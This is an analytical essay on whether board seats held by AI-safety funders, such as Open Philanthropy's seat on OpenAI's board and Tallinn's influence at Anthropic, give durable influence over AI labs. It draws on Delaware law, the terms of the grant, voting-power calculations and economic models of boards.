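# Board Seats for Safety Funders as a Lever on AI Lab Behavior

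## What boards do and why safety funders want seats on them

A board of directors has final authority over a company or charity. Some philanthropists and investors who worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have tried to make AI developers more careful by getting someone onto the developers' boards. A safety funder is a donor, foundation or investor whose stated reason for financing an AI lab is to reduce those dangers. A funder seat is a board seat held by the funder, one of its employees or someone it chooses. The best-known case dates from 2017, when the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, the lab that later made ChatGPT, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky has since left, and so have the four other directors people usually discuss in this connection.

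### What a board decides

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their boards. According to Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board either manages a corporation itself or directs the people who do, unless the charter (the company's founding document) provides otherwise. More than half of the directors normally have to attend a meeting, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of eight, three votes can therefore be enough if five directors attend.

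Boards make a small number of large decisions. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the State of Delaware's website, lists setting long-term plans and strategy, and hiring and firing executives. Boards usually approve the budget too. Mergers and changes of legal structure typically need approval from both the board and the stockholders. OpenAI's board has faced several decisions this large. Local News Matters (2026), reporting testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, described the board's vote on a 2023 contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion, and its dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, that November.

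Managers do nearly everything else. In an AI lab, that includes choosing experiments, training models and, often, deciding when a model is ready for release. OpenAI and Microsoft created a Deployment Safety Board, separate from OpenAI's board of directors, to review risky models before release. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on what officers and employees tell them. *The Delaware Way* adds that directors should read such information critically, but most of what they know about the company still comes from the managers they supervise. A director who wants to slow down a dangerous project therefore usually depends on those managers to learn about it.

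### Nonprofits, subsidiaries and public benefit corporations

The goals directors must pursue depend on the organization's legal form. A nonprofit has no owners and cannot pay out profits. Its directors must use its money for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general can intervene if they don't. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. Because a nonprofit has no stockholders to elect its directors, they commonly choose their own successors. A donor's seat on such a board then depends on the other directors' goodwill unless a contract secures it.

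A nonprofit can also control a for-profit subsidiary, which can sell shares to raise more money than donors will give. Control here mostly means the power to choose the subsidiary's directors. At OpenAI, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the company is OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. A seat on the Foundation's board therefore carries more power, at least formally, than a seat on the company's.

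A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, gives its public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". OpenAI Group is both a PBC and a nonprofit's subsidiary.

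PBC status gives directors more freedom than obligation. In an ordinary company, a high enough bid can oblige the board to sell. Law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter in an Associated Press interview for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), saying that even directors who distrusted Musk would have breached their duties by refusing so rich an offer. In July 2026, however, a Delaware court ruled that PBC directors need not seek the best price when control of the company changes hands, according to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

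That helps directors who want to put the mission ahead of money. It does little about directors who don't. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, and only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance. Those stockholders must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A foundation that gave a grant and owns no stock has no standing to bring such a case. (OpenAI Group has a stricter rule for one class of decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, reports that agreements with two attorneys general oblige its directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security.)

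### Grants, shares and kinds of seat

A grant gives the donor no shares, profits or vote, only whatever the grant agreement provides. An equity investment buys part of the company, and ordinary shares carry a vote on who the directors are. Investors often negotiate for a board seat as well. When Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy left Anthropic's board, one of the remaining directors was Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, an investment firm. Investors also gain when the company grows, which can discourage caution. A donor doesn't have that incentive, but has fewer rights to rely on if the relationship sours.

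People who say a funder "has a board seat" may mean different arrangements, including a voting directorship or an observer role. A voting director takes part in the board's decisions and owes a fiduciary duty (a legal duty of care and loyalty) to the organization, not to the funder. A board observer attends meetings and reads the board's papers but has no vote. In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems act as people intend, would join its own board as a director and OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer.

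A designation right is a written right to name, and usually to remove and replace, a particular director. A contract or the company's charter can grant it. Delaware allows a charter to give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only those holders can vote to remove them without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its board through such shares. A funder with a designation right can name a new director when its current one leaves. Without that right, a funder whose employee sits on the board may lose the seat when the employee leaves it.

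The case that produced the July 2026 ruling shows what a funder can get in writing. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash, and two funds agreed to lend it about $28 million. A governance agreement let them designate seven directors, a majority of the board. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI slightly more money and, by its own description, got a board seat for one named person in return. The comparison is not quite fair, because Cooley notes that the two funds already held about $109 million of MPower's debt and a quarter of its common stock, and MPower badly needed the money. Still, what a funder gets seems to depend largely on how much the recipient needs the money and on what the funder asks for.

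### Why a safety funder wants a seat

When it published its OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially from having a part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the extra research the money would fund. It thought that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within about twenty years, a lab at the frontier would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, so it preferred to be close enough to react rather than back one particular line of research. This reasoning rests on the idea that a lab's choices matter more than its promises, and a director sees those choices and votes on them. OpenAI's stated position had already changed by then. At its launch it stressed distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy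 thought might be dangerous, but its later publications left more room for secrecy. Open Philanthropy welcomed that change, but OpenAI could have moved the other way, and an outsider would have found out only afterwards.

One difficulty with this argument is that a seat seems to do least when it would matter most. If the lab's leaders already share the funder's concerns (Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's as "highly value-aligned"), they will probably make the careful choice anyway. If they don't, a single director will usually be outvoted. A seat can still help when leaders are undecided or busy with other things, because a persistent director can put safety on the agenda. Karnofsky planned to work roughly this way, visiting about once a week and arguing for alignment research and early analysis of policy problems. Open Philanthropy also said explicitly that it would spend a lot for a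 relatively small chance of a very large effect, so a disappointing result would not by itself show that the bet was bad.

### Four tests of durable influence

A board seat can be useful in many small ways without changing what a lab does. Durable safety influence is a stricter standard that requires an effect on the lab's safety decisions that passes four tests.

1. The decision test: did the seat change a decision?
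2. The information test: did it bring the funder's side information it would otherwise lack?
3. The objection test: did it hold when the chief executive objected?
4. The money test: did it outlast the funder's share of the money?

The decision test compares what the lab did with what it would have done if somebody else had held the seat. Good evidence includes a close recorded vote or a plan that managers rewrote after a director objected, but not regular attendance or friendly conversations. The test is hard to apply from outside. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had discussed the matter with Karnofsky wrote that this kind of influence is tough to establish on any board. The commenter described Karnofsky's role as "holding space" for safety and governance and encouraging the leadership to spend time on them.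 That may have mattered a good deal, but it doesn't identify a decision that changed as a result.

The information test counts what the director learns, even if confidentiality forbids passing it on to the funder. It also matters whether the information came through the board seat. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and advised OpenAI, testified that after Musk left the board in 2018 she sometimes passed on news about the lab, and that he had wanted her to keep him informed. She became a director in 2020 and said that from then on she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him. OpenAI's lawyers tried to show otherwise, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). If Zilis's account is right, Musk learned more from her before she joined the board than after.

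The test of a director's power is whether they can prevail when the chief executive objects. A chief executive who agrees with a director will take that director's advice, as they might take anyone's. Chief executives usually sit on the board themselves and have a large say in what reaches the other directors. If the board does overrule the chief executive, its decision also has to last. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on a Friday, and he was chief executive again the following Tuesday.

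A young lab will listen to a donor who pays a large part of its costs, whether or not the donor has a board seat. The $30 million grant was 0.3% of the $10 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI in 2023. A seat passes the money test if, after money on that scale arrives, the funder still holds it or its effects last in the lab's rules or through the director's successors.

The decision and information tests show whether there was influence, and the other two show whether it would last. Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant using questions similar to the first two tests. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to Open Philanthropy's thinking, and how far it still agreed with OpenAI's leaders. The plan listed no question about what would happen if the leaders resisted or if far bigger funders came in.

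### The five directors

Most of the OpenAI dates come from public announcements and from *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber pieced together from tax filings and archived web pages. The record has gaps; for example, an OpenAI post from March 2019 lists Zilis as a director, but the tax filings first include her for 2020, the year she said in court that she joined.

It is disputed whether a funder chose Helen Toner for OpenAI's board. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked Toner, who once worked at Open Philanthropy, to take over his seat. A commenter on Loeber's essay replied that the arrangement had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky might have nominated a successor but could not have imposed one. OpenAI (2021) mentioned the earlier job when it announced her appointment, but presented her as a policy expert from Georgetown University and did not mention a funder's seat. The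 dates support the commenter's account, since three years from March 2017 ended well before Toner joined in September 2021, but they don't show who suggested her.

| Director | Funder link | Dates on board | Manner of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (OpenAI) | Donor | 2015 to February 2018 | Departed; OpenAI cited a possible future conflict with Tesla's AI work |
| Holden Karnofsky (OpenAI) | Head of Open Philanthropy | 2017 to 2021 | Resigned, citing his wife's role at Anthropic |
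| Helen Toner (OpenAI) | Disputed; former Open Philanthropy employee | September 2021 to November 2023 | Left when Altman returned as chief executive |
| Shivon Zilis (OpenAI) | Worked for Musk | 2020 to March 2023 | Resigned |
| Luke Muehlhauser (Anthropic) | Open Philanthropy employee | Until 2024 | Stepped down to focus on Open Philanthropy work |

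## How funders obtain board seats

Foundations took the idea of a funder seat from venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies. The firm that leads an investment round commonly asks for a board seat as part of the deal. The deal usually creates a new class of shares whose holders elect a director. The same documents cover the investment and the seat, so a founder who wants the money has to accept the director.

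### From venture capital to philanthropy

*Virtuous Capital* (Letts, Ryan and Grossman 1997) explained to foundations why venture capitalists take board seats. Many expect only two investments in ten to pay off spectacularly, and a firm with too many failures may scare off the people whose money it invests. From a board seat, an investor can help shape strategy, coach the managers and take part in critical hiring decisions, including replacing founders with professional managers. This takes a lot of time. A venture capitalist looks after perhaps five or six companies at once and usually stays with each for five to seven years. The investor also helps the company raise its next round, which gives the managers a practical reason to listen.

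Most foundations never took a seat on a grantee's board, because they thought it would be intrusive. They lost nothing when a grantee failed, and were more likely to worry about spending too little, because US tax authorities penalize foundations that pay out less than 5% of their assets a year. A typical foundation officer handled hundreds of requests and scores of grants each year. In the five states with the most foundations, only 5.2% of the more than 35,000 grants made in 1995 ran for longer than a year.

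Letts and colleagues wanted foundations to get closer to the organizations they funded, and writers on philanthropy often trace venture philanthropy (grantmaking that copies venture capital) to their article. Their proposals were fairly mild: longer grants, milestones agreed in advance, fewer grants per officer and more staff with management experience. They used investors' board seats as an example of a close relationship but didn't tell foundations to insist on them.

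The model also fits a safety funder less well than it fits an ordinary charity's donor. A venture capitalist and a founder both want the company to grow, and a foundation and its grantee usually agree about which problem to solve, so a director sent by the funder mostly helps people do what they already wanted to do. A safety funder, by contrast, may need a lab to do something it does not want to do, such as hold back a finished model. Venture capitalists do sometimes overrule founders, but they have voting shares and considerable influence over the next funding round.

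### Foundations that took seats

Some funders went further than Letts and colleagues had proposed. *Fund Helps Build the Boards of Grantee Organizations* (Wallace, 2012) described how the Draper Richards Kaplan Foundation, which backs new nonprofits, puts one of its employees on each grantee's board for the three years of the grant. The foundation had not always taken seats. Its executive director, Jenny Shilling Stein, said that without one it missed the important discussions and heard only the board's decisions. If she then disagreed, she became "the big, bad funder coming in and imposing a point of view". As one of eight directors, she could argue her view before the board decided.

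Stein also planned her departure from the start. At Kiva, which connects lenders with small entrepreneurs in developing countries, she thought the directors were strong but not involved enough. In her first year on the board she led several large jobs, including an audit and a review of executive pay, and recruited another director to help with each. That director took the lead in the second year while Stein assisted, and by the third year was doing the work with a different director. This is a sensible way to make a director's work continue after she leaves, but it depends on the other directors wanting to learn, and hardly any director opposes an audit in the first place.

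Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, took board seats at both nonprofits and companies. *Funders on Your Board?* (Cohen, 2010) reports that the firm wanted to provide skilled people as well as money. Cohen had heard less enthusiastic reports from investors affiliated with Social Venture Partners, a network of donors who give both time and money. Those with other jobs found it hard to attend regularly. They also found that their knowledge of business and technology was often of little use to groups working on intractable social problems, and that they frequently learned more from the grantees than they taught them.

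Open Philanthropy's arrangement with OpenAI avoided some of these problems. Karnofsky planned to visit every week. Open Philanthropy also wanted to learn from OpenAI, and hoped the partnership would improve its understanding of AI research and help it form relationships with top researchers.

### The terms of the 2017 OpenAI grant

OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy gave up the chance to decide what its money paid for and relied on a role in governance instead. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money for Open Philanthropy's grants and published the same terms in a shorter notice.

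Karnofsky and one other director were responsible for overseeing OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy didn't name the other director or explain what the oversight involved, so it's unclear how much power the two had. They could have controlled a budget or been able to stop a risky project, or staff could only have been expected to bring such matters to them first.

Karnofsky planned to visit weekly and attend all-hands and other meetings. Most boards meet only a few times a year and hear mainly from senior managers, so the visits would have given him unusually much direct contact with researchers. On paper, they are the strongest part of the deal, at least for the information test. They also took up a sizeable share of his working time as Open Philanthropy's executive director, which the $30 million does not include.

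Karnofsky expected to argue for alignment research, to the extent that there was promising work to do, and for early policy analysis and "high-quality basic research." He also expected to connect OpenAI with groups that focused on AI risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Nothing on this list required OpenAI to slow down or withhold anything, and good basic research might well have sped it up. Although Open Philanthropy called the list preliminary, and OpenAI had little in 2017 that anyone would have wanted to delay, these plans suggest that Karnofsky expected to persuade his colleagues rather than fight them.

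Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. Besides the questions about concrete differences and agreement with OpenAI's leaders, it wanted to know whether OpenAI still seemed to be one of the few leading AI research groups. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly moving it in that direction. In April 2024, four years after the term ended, the grant page had no end-of-term review, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere. Open Philanthropy had not said it would publish the review, so it may well have done one privately.

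Open Philanthropy published the personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then OpenAI researchers, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. (The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.) Ties like these can help a funder get a seat, and Open Philanthropy expected the existing relationships between the two staffs to make communication easier. But such ties also make the judgment behind the grant harder to trust. Open Philanthropy said it had relied largely on its technical advisors in concluding that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two labs that best met its criteria, and at least two of those advisors worked at OpenAI.

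The published terms include no right to name Karnofsky's successor, no fixed length for the seat, no veto over any decision, and no protection if OpenAI changed its legal structure. The grant agreement may have contained more than Open Philanthropy's summary of it. But Karnofsky later described the deal as getting a seat "for a few years" so that Open Philanthropy could help with governance at a crucial early stage. He stayed until 2021, about a year beyond the grant's three-year term.

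Open Philanthropy's argument for buying the seat covered a period of up to twenty years, so a seat lasting only a few years fits it poorly. On that argument, the seat would probably have been most valuable in the later years. The only published way to keep it was to renew the grant, and an offer of renewal gives the funder leverage only while the lab still wants the money.

### The dispute over the price

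Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant equaled 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, and some people thought Open Philanthropy had got a bargain. Hoffman (2017) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, arguing that if the money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most likely Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a venture that took safety seriously. By Hoffman's count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman also recalled people calling it a slap in the face for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older safety group that had received a sixtieth as much.

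Hoffman's readers disputed this in the comments. One of them, Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with the person most closely linking the two organizations, asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement when it already had money, famous founders and all the staff it wanted. The same commenter suggested, without inside knowledge, that OpenAI might have been willing to give the seat away and charged for it only to make it easier to refuse other organizations. Hoffman found this mostly plausible but didn't see it as a rival explanation, since OpenAI would still gain something other than cash. Another reader didn't know of anyone who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman was concerned about people who, a year or so later, would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and take that as a recommendation.

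The most useful objection was that the 3% figure was based on a $1 billion pledge rather than money OpenAI already had, so the grant might have been a much larger share of what OpenAI could actually spend. Hoffman replied that this would make matters worse, because Open Philanthropy would then have substantially enlarged an organization that Hoffman believed was increasing the risk. On this argument, Open Philanthropy either made a grant that was small for OpenAI and mainly supplied its good name, or made a large one and helped build the thing it was worried about.

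Aceso Under Glass pointed out that the second possibility doesn't depend on price, since funding a dangerous lab is a mistake even if the seat is cheap. That seems right, but the dilemma still holds for anyone who shares Hoffman's view of OpenAI. Someone who thinks a well-funded, well-advised OpenAI was safer than the alternatives can accept that the grant was large without seeing that as a problem.

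The forum commenter who had discussed the matter with Karnofsky later gave an account in which the grant mattered less, both to OpenAI's development and to the offer of a board seat. OpenAI would certainly have existed without the grant, since it had already launched in 2015. The commenter thought that without the $30 million, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next funding and created its for-profit arm somewhat before 2019, or its original backers would have given more. On this view, the grant may even have slowed OpenAI slightly by letting it stay a pure nonprofit for longer. The commenter also said that young organizations routinely offer major backers a board seat, and that Altman had welcomed Open Philanthropy to join but didn't mind if it preferred not to.

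Others in that discussion weren't convinced. One wondered why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had cheaper ways to raise money. Another compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to bring in serious investors. Thirty draws give a lab with no other money a 26% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰). A lab that can already afford 300 draws has a 95% chance, and thirty more add only about one percentage point. The numbers are invented, but the disagreement depends on how much money OpenAI had access to in 2017.

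The commenter's account deserves some weight because it draws on messages from the time as well as Karnofsky's memory. But the commenter wrote of Open Philanthropy's part in the deal as something "we" did, and had an obvious interest in the grant looking harmless. The account also doesn't quite match the grant page, where Open Philanthropy said it had made the proposal. Perhaps Altman welcomed an idea that Open Philanthropy had raised first.

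Hoffman was at least partly right about endorsement. Open Philanthropy told the public that OpenAI's leaders shared its values, and it let OpenAI's staff review the text before publishing it. Nobody has shown that investors, recruits or officials acted on the endorsement, so it is hard to say how much it helped OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy's bargaining position probably mattered more than the size of its grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that it often avoids providing too large a share of an organization's funding, and that it was comfortable with this grant because OpenAI had significant money from other sources. That rule is reasonable for a donor that doesn't want grantees to become dependent, but OpenAI's other funding also meant it could do without Open Philanthropy's support. If Altman was pleased to have Karnofsky on the board but did not need the grant, Karnofsky's influence depended on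 goodwill from the beginning.

### Investors who bought shares

A safety funder can also buy part of a company. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has done this more persistently than anyone else in the field. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reported that he had invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, and quoted his reason: "I want to displace money that doesn't care." If a lab is going to raise money anyway, its investors might as well be people who won't push it to hurry. This argument doesn't require a board seat, but it holds only while patient investors can supply the money the lab needs.

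Tallinn had a seat on the board of DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014. The Future of Life Institute, a charity he co-founded, calls him a former "investor director" of the company in its biography *Jaan Tallinn*. In Britain, that term usually means a director whom investors have the right to appoint. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also lists him as a former director and investor. Tallinn says his fund skipped DeepMind's first funding round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Since 1% of the votes is not enough to elect a director, the seat must have depended on an agreement or on the support of other shareholders.

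Tallinn also offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met regularly with Amodei and others there, but ultimately provided no money. Soon after Amodei left to start Anthropic, he and Tallinn discussed an investment. Semafor reported that Tallinn approached Amodei, while Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language article on how the stake made Tallinn a billionaire, reports that Amodei approached Tallinn. Tallinn then led Anthropic's first large investment round, the $124 million Series A of 2021. Anthropic listed Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the other participants.

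Tallinn argued for Luke Muehlhauser to join Anthropic's board instead of joining it himself, because he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser had once run MIRI and by then worked at Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz's fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, so the seat was connected to both investors. Semafor's description of Tallinn as arguing for Muehlhauser sounds more like persuasion than the use of a written right. The lead investor in a first round is well placed to persuade, since the company has few other investors to please.

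Tallinn had the same worry about Anthropic that Hoffman had about OpenAI. He was glad to see a lab that cared about safety, but he called its creation "proliferation" because one more competitor might make everyone go faster. By April 2023 he had decided that his plan had failed. Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company's policy is not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most careful of the labs and said it had delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, over safety concerns. Safety funders hope for decisions like that, but he did not connect the delay to his investment or to Muehlhauser's seat.

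Tallinn has since taken his case to the public. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) reported his call for a moratorium on developing frontier models, and Dina's *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (2026) covered a BBC interview in which he said that AI training should pause. He had invested early and had someone he trusted on the board, but his investments had not achieved such a pause. No single company's board could have imposed one, because he was addressing the whole industry.

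In Anthropic's next round, a much larger investment came with less influence. According to Anthropic, the Series B was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave money to efforts to reduce AI risk, and Tallinn also took part. FTX invested a reported $500 million, four times what the whole Series A had raised, for 13.56% of the company. Amodei told Kantrowitz, in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that Bankman-Fried's interest in safety had made him seem a good fit, but that there were enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that holders of Series B stock, much of which was first bought by FTX, had no voting rights. The two statements agree, but both come from Anthropic and date from after FTX's collapse, when the company had good reason to stress its distance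 from Bankman-Fried.

A board seat attached to shares can pass to whoever buys the shares next, and that buyer may have no interest in safety. After FTX went bankrupt, its stake in Anthropic sold in 2024 for $884 million, which went toward repaying FTX's customers (Fortune, 2025). If FTX had held voting shares or a right to name a director, those might have passed to a buyer Anthropic didn't know. A company can avoid this risk by refusing to give an investor votes, as Anthropic did, but then a well-meaning safety funder doesn't get them either.

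Anthropic has since made it very hard for any investor to buy a seat. According to the October 2026 filing, once Anthropic sells shares to the public, the co-founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes for the seats that the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not fill. Strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Even if other shareholders bought every voting share on the market, they could not elect a director whom the founders opposed, so a safety funder who wanted a seat now would have to persuade the founders or the trustees.

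## What one director can do: votes, information and legal duties

A funder that gets someone onto a lab's board gains one vote and a legal right to see nearly everything the board sees. The vote is worth much less if the other directors vote together, and the right to information mostly helps a director who already knows what to ask for. The law also limits what the director may tell the funder.

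### How often one vote decides

The Banzhaf measure, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, measures one member's voting power. It is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' yes and no votes in which the motion passes if the member votes yes and fails if the member votes no.

When Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI (2018) listed four remaining directors: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Altman and Karnofsky. The bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, gave each director one vote and let a majority of those present decide. With all four present, a motion needed three votes to pass. Karnofsky's vote therefore decided the result only if exactly two of the other three directors voted yes, which happens in three of the eight ways they could vote.

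By 2021 the board had nine members. Five votes were then enough, and one director decided the result when exactly four of the other eight voted yes, or in 70 of 256 splits. Three directors left in 2023, according to a WIRED article that AIPressRoom reposted, and on the remaining board of six the score was 10/32. (The original bylaws allowed at most seven directors, so OpenAI must have amended them at some point. The calculation assumes that it kept the simple majority.)

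These scores are based on the assumption that directors vote independently. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman co-founded OpenAI, and in 2023 all three were executives and made up half the board. The scores change if such insiders vote as a bloc.

| Board | Votes needed | All vote independently | Three insiders vote together | One insider breaks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four directors, 2018 | 3 | 3/8 (38%) | 0 | 1/4 (25%) |
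| Nine directors, 2021 | 5 | 70/256 (27%) | 10/64 (16%) | 30/128 (23%) |
| Six directors, 2023 | 4 | 10/32 (31%) | 1/8 (13%) | 1/4 (25%) |

In 2018 the three founders were a majority of the board, so Karnofsky's vote could not change the result when they agreed. OpenAI said it would soon add another director, but the founders would still have had three of five votes. On the nine-person board, if the founders voted as a bloc, an outsider's vote decided the result when the yes votes came from the bloc and one other outsider, or from four other outsiders without the bloc. Each can happen in five ways, so an outsider's vote was decisive in 10 of the 64 possible combinations of votes by the bloc and the other five outsiders. Having more outsiders on the board therefore did more for Karnofsky's voting power than his own seat had.

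If the three insiders on the six-person board voted together, an outsider's vote decided the result in only one of the eight possible splits among the other members, when the insiders were in favor and both other outsiders were opposed. That share doubled to 1/4 if one insider voted independently, as one did in the vote to remove Altman. The three outsiders together could block any motion but could not pass one. Blocking is useful only for decisions that have to come to the board. If managers can release a model without a board vote, stopping them takes a motion, and in 2023 such a motion needed an insider's support.

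OpenAI has since made it harder to dismiss its chief executive. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), which cites documents from Musk's lawsuit, doing so now takes two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. The effect depends on how many non-employee directors there are. With six, both thresholds are four votes. With seven, the number needed rises from four to five, and each director's score falls from 20/64 to 15/64. The OpenAI Foundation can also get around the rule by replacing the company's directors.

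The Banzhaf measure leaves out anything that happens before the vote. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) quotes the management scholar Joseph Bower's view that formally outvoting a chief executive is "tantamount to firing the CEO". If boards therefore seldom outvote chief executives, a director who changes the chief executive's mind in private may affect more decisions than one who waits for a close vote. Karnofsky could have influenced decisions this way in 2018, even though his Banzhaf score was zero.

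The measure also takes the list of motions as given. Fortune (2023) noted that a board's chair usually decides when and where the board meets. Under OpenAI's original bylaws, the president presided over meetings, and either the president or any two directors could call a special meeting. Karnofsky would have needed another director to join him in calling one that the president didn't want.

### Formal and real authority

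Even a majority may decide very little if it doesn't understand what it is voting on. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as the company's management, must choose one of several projects or none. At first, neither knows what any project would bring.

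Both can investigate, at a cost. The principal learns the facts with probability E and the agent with probability e. A principal who knows the facts picks her own favorite project, worth B to her. If she doesn't know them, choosing for herself is too risky, because some projects would be very bad. She therefore approves whatever the agent proposes, which on average brings her a fraction α of B. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect

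EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose a board learns the facts for itself 10% of the time, while its managers know them 90% of the time. The board then chooses its own preferred option in 10% of cases and approves the managers' preferred option in 81%. In the other 9%, nobody knows enough to propose anything. The managers therefore have real authority over most decisions, even though the board has formal authority over all of them.

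Aghion and Tirole show that an agent gains more real authority when the principal has too much to oversee or too little time. They mention directors who see the annual report only once it is finished and usually have to approve it. OpenAI's nonprofit board may have had even less information. Toner testified in May 2026 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). If that is right, the directors had no chance to approve the launch beforehand.

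A principal can sometimes do better than approving blindly. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the plausible projects would harm the principal and the agent can prove which one it is. The principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. A lab's board could likewise decline to approve a model until managers produced evidence that it lacked some dangerous ability. But only a majority can refuse on the board's behalf. The evidence must also be checkable, and claims about what an AI system will do are often difficult to check.

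The model also covers whether an agent will volunteer what he knows. Suppose he has information that would make it easier for the principal to investigate. If she learns the facts and picks her favorite option, he gets on average a fraction β of what his own favorite would bring him. If she doesn't, he gets his favorite with probability e, the chance that he knows the facts himself. He therefore helps her only if β is greater than e. A manager who knows the facts 90% of the time, but expects the board's choice to bring him only half of what his own would, does better by keeping quiet. An agent who holds the formal authority himself always gains from the principal knowing more, at least if telling her has no downside for him.

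### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Adams and Ferreira applied a similar idea specifically to boards. (The *Journal of Finance* published their paper in 2007.) A board both advises the chief executive and monitors them, which in this model means trying to take the choice of project out of their hands. The result depends on four assumptions:

- The chief executive values control and so dislikes monitoring.
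- Advice makes the company more valuable without taking control away, so the chief executive likes it.
- The board does both jobs better when it knows more.
- The board depends on the chief executive for much of what it knows about the company.

In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive first decides whether to tell the board which set of projects is worth considering, and the board then decides how closely to monitor. The board's independence, I, is a number between 0 and 1, and a more independent board finds monitoring easier. In equilibrium, the board takes control with probability I(σ² + g²) if it has been told and Ig² if it hasn't. Here g is the gap between the chief executive's preferred project and the best one for shareholders, and σ² is the uncertainty that remains after the board has given its advice. Telling the board therefore raises the chief executive's chance of losing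 control by Iσ².

The chief executive tells the board if

(σ²_M − σ²) + Iσ²(σ² − b) ≥ 0,

where σ²_M is the uncertainty without useful advice and b is the value the chief executive puts on staying in control. The first bracket is the gain from better advice. The rest combines the cost of losing control more often with a small benefit, which is that a board that does take over will at least choose well.

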